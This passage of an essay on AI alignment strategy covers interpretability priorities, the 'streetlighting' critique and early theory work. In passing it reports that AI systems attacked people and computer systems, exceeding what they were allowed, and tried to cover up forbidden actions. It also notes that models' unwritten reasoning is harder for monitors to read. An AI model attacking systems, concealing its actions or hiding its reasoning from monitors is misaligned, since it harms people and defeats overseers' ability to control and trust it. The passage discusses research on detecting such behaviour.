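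Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work. It now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while methods for translating a model's internal activity into text had proved tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such methods, though Lindsey does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

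Lindsey also explains that the work had become urgent because Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been thinking. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

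Wentworth's supporters can say that the team's change of goals is streetlighting. It had an ambitious goal that might have helped with a superintelligence, found it hard, and replaced it with goals that produce results within 18 months. Soares had complained in 2022 that interpretability researchers were aiming at much less ambitious and more achievable targets than the one that would matter most.

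His critics can say that the problems have changed since 2022, when hardly anyone had a misbehaving AI to investigate. By late 2026 Anthropic had several incidents to explain. A method that reveals what a model is thinking but not writing down would also be useful against item 31 of Yudkowsky's list, on AI that hides its intentions. The team also did not pretend that the original project was succeeding, as it would have had good reason to do in a field that rewarded only the appearance of progress.

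Whether this was a good decision depends partly on how close full understanding was. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire is much more hopeful than Lindsey. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas together. A famous neuron in an image-recognition model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks it was responding to a V shape that both share. He finds that, after ordinary improvements in design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer of such a model are easy to interpret.

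If he is right, the two teams gave up much of their search just as somebody found a better way to search. But *Media Monitor* also mentions two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

### Ngo's diagnosis and the early plans

Richard Ngo later made a diagnosis close to Wentworth's, saying that large parts of the field do not even aspire to the type of work that could solve misalignment. Item 38 of Yudkowsky's list describes researchers who at least want to appear to be solving the lethal problems, whereas Ngo says many have stopped aiming at a solution and would be satisfied with making things somewhat safer.

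One reply listed several kinds of current work that could each prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring a model's written reasoning, limiting the harm a misaligned AI can do, and using AI to help people supervise other AI systems. None of these would give a superintelligence the right goals, but they might keep somewhat weaker systems under control for long enough to matter. Somebody else in the discussion suggested that looking for principled approaches often produces more ideas than looking for the easiest fix that mostly works. In this person's view, the safety community had probably focused too much on principled approaches in the past, and the current generation might be focusing too much on easy fixes.

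Defenders of current research also object that the early plans of the rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, were themselves misjudged. Those plans aimed at the whole problem, but in 2001 Yudkowsky planned for his own small team to build a superhuman AI, and much of MIRI's later theory concerned idealised agents, sometimes with unlimited computing power. One critic thought the field's biggest mistake had been waiting too long to experiment on real machine-learning systems. Another pointed out that many agendas leading researchers were pursuing in 2018 have made little progress since, and thought too much effort had gone into decision theory.

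A defender of the theorists answered that studying what happens with unlimited resources is standard throughout science, including machine learning. That is true, but it does not explain why so little of the work led to a method that anyone could use. The early theorists avoided streetlighting, but they mostly did not find solutions either.

The two approaches also differ in how soon people discover that they are wrong. Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after spending much of one year on them, because it could compare them with simpler methods on real tasks. MIRI worked on technical alignment for nearly two decades before it mostly stopped. But such comparisons work only for problems that today's models already have, and Wentworth and Soares worry mainly about problems that have not appeared yet.
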